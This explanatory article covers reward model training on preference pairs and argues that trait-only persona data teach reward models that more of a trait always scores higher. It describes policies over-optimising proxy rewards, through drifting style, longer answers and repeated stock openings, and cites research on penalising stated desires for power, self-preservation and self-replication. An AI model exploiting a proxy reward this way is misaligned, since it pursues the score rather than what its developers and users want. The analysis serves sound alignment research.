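# Preference data mixtures in reward model training, and reward models that learn a single trait

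## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for how good the answer is. People can compare some tens of thousands of answers by hand, but training a language model requires judgements on many more, so developers of AI assistants train a reward model on the human comparisons and use it to score the rest. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Older papers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, call the reward model a "preference model".

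### One preference pair, from label to score

Lambert gives an example of a preference pair in *Lecture 2* of his online course on RLHF. The prompt is a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to "the way light interacts with the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks the first. In its standard form, the pair consists only of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It doesn't record how much better the first answer was or why the annotator preferred it.

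Annotators often rank several answers at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. The labels were noisy, and two contractors who looked at the same comparison agreed 72.6% of the time.

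To build the reward model, developers usually start from a language model that already handles text well. They remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. What remains is to turn the annotators' choices into a training signal, and for that nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It makes the probability that a judge prefers one answer depend on the difference between the two scores:

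P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose an untrained reward model gives both sky answers a score of 0. The formula then puts the probability of the annotator's choice at 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the Rayleigh answer to +1 and the vague one to −1, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 2.13. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over all pairs. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can score answers that no annotator has seen. Whatever pattern raised the Rayleigh answer's score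 will also raise the scores of other answers that fit the pattern. One pair is not enough to determine whether that pattern is "explains the mechanism", "uses a technical term" or "sounds formal".

Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Its loss contains only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both, or any other amount that depends only on the prompt, changes nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states formally that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the training objective described below. If an answer about the sky scores 3 and an answer about taxes scores 1, the scores therefore give no reason to think the first answer is better. Because the loss doesn't set a zero point, OpenAI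 had to set one by hand, shifting InstructGPT's scores until the answers its contractors had written averaged 0.

The reward model can learn only from how the chosen and rejected answers differ, because subtracting one score from the other cancels out any quality that adds the same amount to both. A pair of equally polite answers therefore carries no information about how much politeness is worth.

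### Training the policy against the score

The language model that developers want to improve is called the policy. During reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left unchecked, this goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble the ones in its training pairs. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity that training maximises, on average over the policy's own answers, is

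r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to the answer and π_ref(y|x) is the probability the starting model gives to it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. Its strength is β. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having it: it keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer.

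How much protection a given β buys is easier to see from the exact solution of this problem, which is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. So the best policy is the starting model with every answer reweighted by its score, and a small β makes the reweighting steep. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a typical setting of β = 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for the largest reward models, on the view that better reward models are harder to exploit and can do with a weaker penalty. Put those values into the formula and take two answers that were equally likely at the start, one of which scores 0.2 points above the other. At β = 0.05 the higher-scoring answer ends up about 55 times as likely as its rival, and at β = 0.0325 about 470 times. That is arithmetic about the optimum, which real training only approximates,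 but it gives a fair idea of how a slight and consistent leaning in the reward model can become a strong habit in the policy.

The same solution opens a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. They rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is very expensive to compute, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

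loss = −log σ( β · log( π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ) )

With this loss, developers can train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives simpler implementation and steadier training as the main gains. DPO still raises the questions that surround reward models, because the policy has an implicit reward, the β-weighted log ratio in the formula, and the pairs shape that reward under the same Bradley–Terry assumption. In practice, plain DPO trains only on the answers in its dataset, whereas reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score, including answers unlike any in the pairs.

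### General preferences and preferences for a persona

InstructGPT's training prompts covered many tasks. By OpenAI's count, 45.6% were requests for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% were requests for ideas. The rest included chat, rewriting and summarising. The contractors judged which answer served the user better, whatever the task. Pairs judged this way are general preference data. In 2022 Anthropic released a widely used public set that, after cleaning, has roughly 45,000 pairs labelled for helpfulness and roughly 45,000 labelled for harmlessness.

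In *Everyone Deserves A Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) distinguish general preferences, which they take to reflect values common to all people, from customised ones, which belong to a particular group or situation. Their example is the question of which films are the most valuable. Someone in a film seminar may want an answer about acting and cinematography, and the same person at a business event may want box-office figures. Both preferences are reasonable, but they lead to contradictory labels on the same pair of answers.

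Persona data are usually made in much the same way as the customised pairs that Cheng and colleagues gathered. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions as an experienced practitioner in each of four fields: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. A system prompt, the standing instruction that a chatbot receives before the conversation starts, set the role. For the business data, they marked the business answer as chosen and an answer from another field as rejected. They did the same for the other fields, which gave 52,000 comparisons. The same answer could be chosen in one field's data and rejected in another's. No annotator compared the two answers, so the label depended entirely on the role ChatGPT had been given when it wrote each one.

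Replacing "business practitioner" with "sarcastic assistant" or "gentle assistant" makes the method produce pairs for a persona. Any persona, tone or style that an answer can show to a greater or lesser degree counts as a trait, and data are trait-only if the chosen answer in every pair shows more of the target trait. Such data are cheap to produce because a language model can write all of them. The reason for the choice is the same in every trait-only pair, whereas in general preference data a helpfulness annotator may have picked one answer for its accuracy, another for its brevity and a third for its tone. The Bradley–Terry loss does not account for this difference.

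### Character training

Developers use such data for character training, the part of post-training (everything after a model's initial training on text) meant to give an assistant a chosen persona. In *Lecture 13* of the same course, Lambert stresses that character training involves no new algorithms, only the usual ones aimed at the manner of the answer. He also describes it as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

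The fullest example comes from *Open Character Training* by Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), who published their code, data and models. They trained three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, on 11 personas, including humorous, poetic, sycophantic and deliberately malicious ones. For each persona they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. In one statement, the humorous assistant commits to finding thoughtful ways to bring levity even to serious topics.

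Maiya and colleagues next generated preference pairs, using prompts from a general instruction dataset and questions written to bring out the persona. A larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen answers. Its system prompt contained the constitution and instructions to embody the traits without mentioning them. The student, which is the model being trained, answered the same prompts without the constitution, and its answers were used as the rejected ones. The researchers then ran DPO on the pairs with β = 0.1, leaving the system prompt out of the training data so that the student had to learn the persona as its default behaviour. The chosen and rejected answers differ in more than persona because two different models wrote them.

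After DPO, the student writes 1,000 responses to each of ten reflective prompts, such as a request for a long encyclopaedia-style biography of itself, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with another copy of itself. The last stage is ordinary fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts, which seems to make the persona more persistent. In one test, the original model answered a prompt with no persona, and the trained model then continued the conversation. A classifier tried to identify the persona from the continuation. For Llama, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.79 after DPO alone and 0.95 after the full pipeline.

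Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training did not degrade general ability, except under the malicious persona. Their figures mostly support this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving persona and to 47.9 with the one devoted to human flourishing. These results are about policies, and the pipeline contains no separate reward model. A blogger, mo, later added one in a post also titled *Open Character Training*.

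*Claude's Character*, a June 2024 post by Anthropic, names Claude 3 as the first model to go through character training. It describes the method as a variant of the company's Constitutional AI, in which a model applies written principles to its own answers. Researchers listed traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and a commitment to telling the truth. Claude generated messages a user might send that related to a trait, such as questions about values. It was then shown the traits, wrote several answers to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted its character. Anthropic trained a preference model on the resulting data, which contained no human feedback, although researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

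These pairs differ from those in *Open Character Training* because Claude wrote all the candidate answers with the traits in view, so the ranking separates answers that fit the character well from answers that fit it slightly less well. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to "nudge" Claude's general behaviour towards the traits and did not want Claude to treat them as rules. It is less clear how a preference model trained on such rankings would limit the effect to a nudge. The post does not give the dataset's size, report any test of the preference model, or state whether the same training run included general helpfulness pairs.

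Methods have since changed. According to Lambert, Anthropic confirmed in late 2025 that it had trained models directly on a long document describing who Claude should be. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) combined synthetic documents and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Instead of a learned reward model, they used a language model that checked each answer against the constitution and gave the reward. A learned reward model is still an obvious choice for anyone who already has persona pairs and a standard RLHF pipeline, and the pairs are easy to make. It is therefore useful to know what a reward model learns when all its pairs favour one persona.

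## Why trait-only pairs teach that more is always better

Suppose a developer wants a warmer assistant and trains a reward model on 10,000 pairs in which the chosen answer is always the warmer one. The developer usually wants only a moderate increase, but the reward model is more likely to learn that more warmth always earns a higher score. This has three causes, and fixing one may not fix the others. First, the pairs contain no comparison that shows where warmth becomes excessive. Second, when every label agrees, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the score rises more steeply with warmth. Third, if two different language models wrote the two sides, the score can end up tracking one model's writing style more than its warmth.

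### The pairs leave the shape of the reward open

Let t stand for how strongly an answer shows the trait, with the starting model's ordinary answers at t = 0 and the persona answers in the training set at t = 1. Every pair then compares level 1 with level 0, and the loss depends only on r(1) − r(0). The scores r(2) and r(3) don't appear in it. Many reward functions therefore fit the pairs equally well. Three of them, each with a gap of 2.2 points between the two levels, look like this:

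| Reward function | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising: 2.2t | 0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 0.105 |
| Rises to t = 1, then stays flat | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.105 |
| Peaks at t = 1: 4.4t − 2.2t² | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | −6.6 | 0.105 |

Neither a million more pairs of the same kind nor the usual check of accuracy on held-out pairs would distinguish these functions, because all three rank the chosen answer first every time.

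Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give an example with three possible answers in which the data compare only the first two. Any policy with the right ratio between the probabilities of those two answers is a perfect solution for the loss they study, whatever probability it gives the third. The solution is unique if the data cover every answer the starting model can produce. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, find a similar limit in a statistical analysis. Their guarantee that Bradley–Terry training recovers the true preference probabilities applies only to pairs that the data compare.

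Collecting a wider range of trait levels doesn't help if the labelling rule stays the same. Suppose the data also include pairs that compare level 2 with level 1 and level 3 with level 2, and the answer with more of the trait is always marked as chosen. These pairs provide information about r(3), but of the three functions, only the rising one fits them. Trait-only pairs can leave the reward at high levels undetermined or favour high levels, but they can't penalise them, because a pair in which a moderate answer beats an excessive one is by definition not trait-only. A single pair in which level 1 beats level 3 is enough to separate the functions, since the loss on it is 4.4 for the rising function, 0.69 for the flat one, and practically zero for the peaked one.

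Which function will a network settle on when the pairs allow several? Part of the answer depends on how developers make persona data. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two sources, the ideal Bradley–Terry score is

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) )

where p₊ is the probability that the source of the chosen answers writes y and p₋ is the same for the source of the rejected ones. Persona pairs often fit this description fairly well, with a model under a persona prompt as one source and a model without it as the other.

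Suppose the strength of a single trait, t, follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in both sources, centred on 1 for the persona answers and on 0 for the ordinary ones. The log ratio in the formula is then t − ½, which keeps rising as t increases. If the persona answers vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the log ratio peaks at about t = 1.33. The peak exists because some ordinary answers show a great deal of the trait and are still rejected. A careful developer might well remove those pairs as mistakes, so that the chosen answer always shows more of the trait, but in this model they are the only evidence that too much of the trait is bad.

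### Unanimous labels keep making the slope steeper

The rising function can be written as r = wt, where w is the weight the reward model puts on the trait. If t differs by 1 in every pair and the labels all agree, the loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.313 at w = 1, 0.049 at w = 3 and 0.0025 at w = 6. No value of w is best, because a larger one always lowers the loss further. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes the same point in a different setting, noting that a model built for noisy choices can approach perfectly consistent ones by scaling up the reward.

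In practice w stops growing because training ends or a penalty on large weights limits it. Later steps also change w less. Under plain gradient descent, reaching w = 6 takes about 18 times as long as reaching w = 3. So the number of training steps and the learning rate determine how much the trait adds to the reward, although neither depends on how much of the trait users want.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the KL penalty weakens as preference labels approach unanimity. If one answer always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap between their scores. The formula for the best policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. They point out that unanimity can easily arise by chance in human data. If 80% of people prefer an answer and only three people vote, the chance that all three prefer it is about 51%. Persona data are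 always unanimous, because the role given to the writer decides every label.

A separate reward model gives some protection here. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that explicit reward models tend to underfit unanimous labels, which keeps the reward gap finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this protection because it fits the policy to the labels directly. In one of their simulations, the data compared each pair of three possible answers once, and the results gave a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the top answer at every penalty strength they tried.

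Their own method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with one that is minimised at a finite gap. When a policy starts out indifferent between two answers and the labels are unanimous, IPO gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)). This is 0.73 at β = 0.5, so the penalty has an effect, but 0.993 at β = 0.1, the value Maiya and colleagues used for their DPO runs on personas. These simulations used three or four abstract answers and no language model, so they illustrate the mechanism but give little evidence of its size in a real system.

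Label noise changes the calculation. If 10% of the labels are reversed, the average loss is

0.9 · log(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1 · log(1 + e^w)

and it has a minimum where σ(w) = 0.9, at w = ln 9, or about 2.2. With 1% reversed the minimum moves to 4.6. Human annotators supply this noise without being asked. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and if each of them erred independently and at the same rate, that rate was about 16%, which would hold the slope to around 1.6 per unit. This is a rough estimate, since real disagreements cluster on close calls.

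So noise limits how steeply the reward rises with the trait, but it doesn't make the reward fall at higher levels, because the reversed pairs still compare only levels 0 and 1. Adding random label errors to trait-only data would slow a policy's drift towards the trait, but it wouldn't create a level at which the drift stops.

### Surface style is the easiest difference to learn

So far, t has stood for the trait the developer had in mind. But a reward model receives only text, and in many persona datasets the two sides differ in more than the trait. Maiya and colleagues, for instance, paired GLM 4.5 Air's answers with the student's. With such pairs, the ideal score in the formula from Pukdee and colleagues measures which model probably wrote the answer. It depends on each model's typical length, openings, formatting and vocabulary as well as the persona.

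Nothing in the pairs shows which of these differences the developer cares about, and gradient descent favours the larger ones. Suppose a scoring layer has two inputs, persona and style, whose weights both start at zero, and the two answers in every pair differ by 1 on persona and 3 on style. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to those differences, so the style weight stays three times as large as the persona weight. Each input contributes its weight times its difference to the score gap, so style accounts for 90% of it. An answer in GLM's usual style with no persona would therefore get nine times as much credit as one with the full persona in the student's style. A real reward model also adjusts its internal features during training, so the exact split won't carry over, but larger differences probably still have an advantage.

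Some evidence suggests that preference data reward attention to conspicuous features more generally. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) truncated the answers in preference datasets at various points and trained reward models and DPO models on what was left. They conclude that the signal distinguishing preferred answers is often concentrated in the early tokens (the first words or word fragments), and they call such signals shallow. Opening phrases are shallow in this sense, and they also tend to be where a persona is most obvious. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, name response length and an overly agreeable tone as cues that reward models often overfit to.

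The blogger mo ran into this problem with persona data. mo trained a reward model on sycophancy pairs made by the method of Maiya and colleagues, with Llama 3.1 8B as the student. The policy that mo then trained against it began giving shorter answers and repeatedly opening them with "A bold". mo's diagnosis was that the reward model "functions as a style classifier rather than a character evaluator". This is one practitioner's interpretation of one persona on one small model, and the post doesn't report a test that varies style and persona separately. The post also describes mixing general helpfulness pairs into the reward model's training but later leaves that step to future work, so it is unclear whether mo did it.

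Using one model to write both responses in a pair removes the difference in authorship. Anthropic did this for Claude 3, and Cheng and colleagues did it with ChatGPT. The benefit is limited because a persona prompt can introduce stock phrases. A model told to be humorous may begin half its answers with the same joke formula, which is then the easiest difference to detect.

Networks also tend to learn style cues because they can detect them without using the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) examines how the gap between two answers' scores changes when the original prompt is replaced with others. In the failure it illustrates, the gap depends too heavily on the answers alone, and the reward model generalises poorly to new combinations of prompt and answer. Trait-only data make this failure more likely, because a network can often pick the warmer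 or more sarcastic answer without reading the question. The reward model would then favour a joke whether the user asked for a limerick or asked about a drug overdose.

A reward model has collapsed onto a trait when its scores follow that trait and little else. The technical term "reward collapse" refers to a different problem, which affects reward models trained on rankings of several answers per prompt. If training continues until the model fits the rankings almost perfectly, the distribution of scores comes out much the same for every prompt. A request for a poem, which has many decent answers, then produces a similar spread of scores to a factual question with one right answer. This happens because the ranking loss doesn't take the type of prompt into account, and the proposed remedy is a loss that varies with the prompt. Reward collapse can happen with varied, well-labelled general preference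 data in which no single trait dominates.

### What optimisation does with a reward that keeps rising

A toy calculation gives an idea of how far optimisation can carry a policy along such a slope. Suppose trait strength in the starting model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is wt. The best policy reweights each answer by exp(r/β), so

π*(t) ∝ exp(−t²/2) · exp(wt/β)

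which is again a normal distribution with variance 1, but with its mean at w/β. For w = 2.2 and β = 0.5 the mean is 4.4. The pairs compared levels 0 and 1. The starting model would produce an answer at 4.4 or beyond about once in 185,000 attempts, and after optimisation that is a middling answer.

Only the ratio w/β matters here, so doubling the penalty has no net effect if longer training has also doubled the slope. A β of 0.5 is also a stronger penalty than is typical. At β = 0.05, a common setting, the formula gives a mean of 44, a value no text could have.

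The other two functions in the table fit the training pairs as well as the rising function does, but they give very different results. At β = 0.5, the function that stays flat after level 1 moves the average trait strength to about 1.3, and the function that peaks at level 1 moves it to 0.9. As β approaches zero, these averages approach 1.5 and 1.0, while the average under the rising function grows without limit. In this model, the shape of the reward function matters much more than the strength of the penalty, and trait-only pairs don't determine that shape.

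This argument assumes that one number describes the trait, that the policy can change that number without changing anything else, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that the reward stays linear at every trait level. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Text limits how strong a trait can get, since an answer in which every sentence is sarcastic has little room for more sarcasm. Many reward models also normalise their final internal vector before the scoring layer, which puts an upper bound on any score. A neural reward model might therefore flatten out at high trait levels. That would prevent the worst of the policy's drift, but the reward still wouldn't penalise excess.

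### How far neural reward models extrapolate

The best-known measurements of what happens at a distance come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs, on which they trained smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. This is over-optimisation, and they found that two simple formulas described the gold score well:

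R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each case. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The coefficient b, which controls the decline, became smaller as the proxy models grew.

Gao and colleagues explain that if a proxy's only fault were well-behaved random error, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would not fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the training range, and their example resembles the problem with persona pairs. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns that longer is always better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues also report seeing policies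 in other InstructGPT experiments produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

In the toy model, the average reward equals w·√(2·KL), which is a straight line when plotted against the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly this way, although a straight line did not fit well enough to predict them. This is indirect support at best, because a proxy score can grow steadily for many reasons besides a single linear trait. The KL divergences in the toy model and their experiments are at least comparable. Shifting the mean to 4.4 corresponds to 9.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and best-of-60,000, the largest setting they tried, corresponds to about 10.

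They also measured the effect of the KL penalty. Raising it made the policy stop earlier, but the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same as without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, though they cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds for personas, a developer with a collapsed reward model can use β to choose how much of the trait to accept, but changing β won't make the reward model any better at judging answers.

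DPO shows the same pattern without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The paper also comes closest to testing extrapolation along a single feature. Models with less capacity or a smaller KL budget extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Length is much easier to measure than warmth or humour, so the result may not transfer fully to personas, but it suggests that a smoothly rising reward is a reasonable default expectation for small models.

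One of mo's results is some evidence against this. The first runs started from a policy already trained on the chosen answers. When mo started from the ordinary instruction-tuned model instead, with a KL penalty of up to 0.1, the odd openings disappeared but no sycophancy developed. mo thought the reward model gave the policy no useful signal on that model's own answers. A reward that rose steadily with sycophancy should have made the policy more sycophantic from any starting point. The reward model may instead have learned a sharp boundary between two writing styles and given nearly constant reward on each side. The stronger KL penalty may also have contributed, since mo changed both the penalty and the starting model.

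It is tempting to think that more data would solve all this, and for ordinary over-optimisation it does help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased the training set from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. By their formula, the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

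√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The predicted dependence on M fitted well, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for clean labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 for noisy ones. They tested it by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, and did not train a policy. Returns diminish quickly. By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best gain by only about 40%. It also implies that the KL budget should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

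That budget rule would be misleading for trait-only data. Aouad and colleagues drew both answers in each pair from the same model and let the gold model decide the winner, so an answer with too much of some quality could lose. Their theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the answers' true quality, and that the labels reflect that quality. In a trait-only dataset, the labels stop reflecting quality once the trait becomes excessive. A developer who increased such a dataset from 10,000 pairs to 100,000 could estimate the gap between levels 0 and 1 more precisely, but would have no better grounds for letting the policy move to level 3.

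## What trait-focused reward models have learned in practice

Most of the evidence so far comes from formulas, toy calculations and experiments on general preferences, but four published accounts describe what happened when developers used rewards to target a particular trait in a working language model. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, report experiments at Anthropic on reward models that give lower scores to answers expressing traits such as a desire for power. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaFeedback*, trained small reward models to prefer answers tailored to a particular user. The blogger mo trained a reward model for a sycophantic persona. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit in ChatGPT to a reward for its "Nerdy" personality.

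The designs differ in ways that limit what each case can show:

| | Kundu and colleagues | Tao and colleagues | mo | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Avoiding five tendencies, such as a stated desire for power | Fit with a user's profile | Sycophancy | Playful, nerdy style |
| Writer of the two answers | One model | One model, with and without the profile | Two different models | Not stated |
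| Source of the label | A language model applying written principles | The way the pair was made | The way the pair was made | Not stated |
| General pairs in the reward model's data | None in the trait model; half in two of the three models used for reinforcement learning | About 27% | Unclear | Not stated |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, but not against the trait model | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the four trained both a trait-only reward model and a blended one for the same persona and then used each to train a policy. Kundu and colleagues came closest by comparing reinforcement learning with and without helpfulness data in the reward model, but the reward models in that comparison followed a broad ethical principle rather than a single trait.

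### How well the reward models recognise the trait

Kundu and colleagues chose five tendencies that can appear in an assistant's answers: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on a self-identity. They stress that these are properties of text, and they make no claim about whether a model desires anything. The reward model had to prefer the answer that showed less of the tendency, so its target trait was a kind of modesty and caution.

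For each of the five tendencies, a language model wrote nearly 20,000 questions, 98,777 in all. One was whether the assistant would copy itself if it found out that it could. An assistant model with 6.4 billion parameters answered each question twice. A model with 175 billion parameters then chose between the two answers using a written principle, such as preferring the response that shows less desire for power and control. The researchers drew the principle for each comparison at random from four written for that tendency. They trained a single reward model on all the comparisons.

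These pairs avoid two weaknesses of typical persona data. One model wrote both answers, so authorship doesn't give the label away. Kundu and colleagues also used the labelling model's probabilities as training targets, so the labels are not unanimous. The best score gap is therefore finite, as it is with noisy labels. It is about 1.4 if the labelling model gave the preferred answer a probability of 0.8. Choosing the principle at random probably added noise as well. For self-identity, one principle favours the answer with greater belief in the continuity of identity, and another favours the answer that avoids implying a persistent identity, so similar pairs could receive opposite labels.

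The researchers tested the reward model on nine sets of about 1,000 questions each. Most questions present a statement and ask whether the assistant would say it, and the reward model passes if it scores the harmless reply higher. The largest trait model, with 175 billion parameters, did significantly better than two general reward models of the same size, one trained on helpfulness comparisons and the other on helpfulness and harmlessness. The test replies are mostly just "Yes" or "No", whereas the training pairs contained full answers, so the model must have learned more than a few stock phrases.

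The reward model also did reasonably well on tendencies it was not trained on, including Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. This transfer doesn't show how sophisticated the learned rule was, because a simple preference for assistants that say they have no wishes of their own might carry over to many of these questions.

Model size mattered a great deal. Kundu and colleagues trained models with 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters on the same data, and most of the improvement came between 52 and 175 billion. The 52-billion model did reasonably well on the desire for survival, the desire for power and the taste for risk, but worse on the other tendencies. Language models of any given size have improved greatly since 2023, so the threshold is unlikely to hold today. The result still gives some reason to doubt that a small reward model will learn a subtle trait as well as a large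 one from the same pairs.

Tao and colleagues trained much smaller reward models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The personas in this study describe users. Each profile covers a user's occupation, personality and habits, and the reward model should prefer the answer that suits that user. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote both answers in each of 10,000 training pairs. It was given the profile only for the chosen answer.

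Tao and colleagues describe only these persona pairs in the main text, but they explain in an appendix that they added 3,632 pairs from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of helpfulness ratings. They picked pairs in which the chosen answer was rated at least two points more helpful than the rejected one. The training data was therefore about 73% persona pairs and 27% general ones. For comparison, they trained the same base models on HelpSteer2 data alone.

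They tested both versions on 8,298 choices that human evaluators had annotated. Some of the questions arise from a particular user's life, and others are everyday questions matched to a profile. In the Easy tier, one answer fits the user and the other is generic or unsuited to the profile. In the Medium and Hard tiers, the choice is between two answers of similar quality with slightly different degrees of personalisation and helpfulness, and the nine evaluators agreed less often on the Hard ones. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on the user-specific questions was as follows:

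| Base model | Training data | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | HelpSteer2 only | 33.6% | 61.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | HelpSteer2 and persona pairs | 85.9% | 68.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HelpSteer2 only | 59.6% | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HelpSteer2 and persona pairs | 88.7% | 71.2% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 2B | HelpSteer2 only | 71.7% | 64.2% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 2B | HelpSteer2 and persona pairs | 88.5% | 71.5% | 61.0% |

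Adding the persona pairs raised accuracy by 17 to 52 points in the Easy tier, by about 7 in the Medium tier and by only 2 to 4 in the Hard tier. The Easy tier mostly repeats the contrast in the training pairs, which is whether an answer uses the profile at all. The reward models learned this contrast well but learned much less about which of two tailored answers is better, as would be expected from pairs that only compare some use of the profile with none.

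The human evaluators sometimes rejected an answer for being too personalised. In one example, a user asks for a thrilling film with creative action scenes. The rejected answer recommends a suitable series but also mentions the user's physics notebook, bicycle and game sketches. The evaluators preferred a plainer recommendation of the same series. The reward models could not learn this preference from the persona pairs in their training data, because the tailored answer was always the preferred one. Tao and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for such cases, so it is unknown whether their reward models penalise or reward excessive personalisation.

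The researchers also tested several existing reward models without giving them persona training. The best, a general reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 85.2% on the Easy user-specific questions, 75.9% on the Medium ones and 70.2% on the Hard ones. The three small blended models scored higher than it on the Easy questions and lower on the others. The difference in size makes this a poor test of the training data, but it suggests that training on persona pairs cannot replace a capable general reward model when the differences between responses are subtle.

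*The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, a personal blog post, trained a reward model based on Qwen3 8B on 3,074 pairs in which an honest answer beat a sycophantic one. The model learned this consistent contrast quickly, reaching 90% accuracy by the tenth training step and ending at 95.7% on held-out pairs. The margin between honest and sycophantic answers was 6.89 points, which corresponds to 99.9% confidence under the Bradley–Terry formula. If that margin is typical of the held-out pairs, the model was much more confident than its 4.3% error rate justified. Unanimous labels would be expected to produce this kind of overconfidence.

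### Shortcuts in the training pairs

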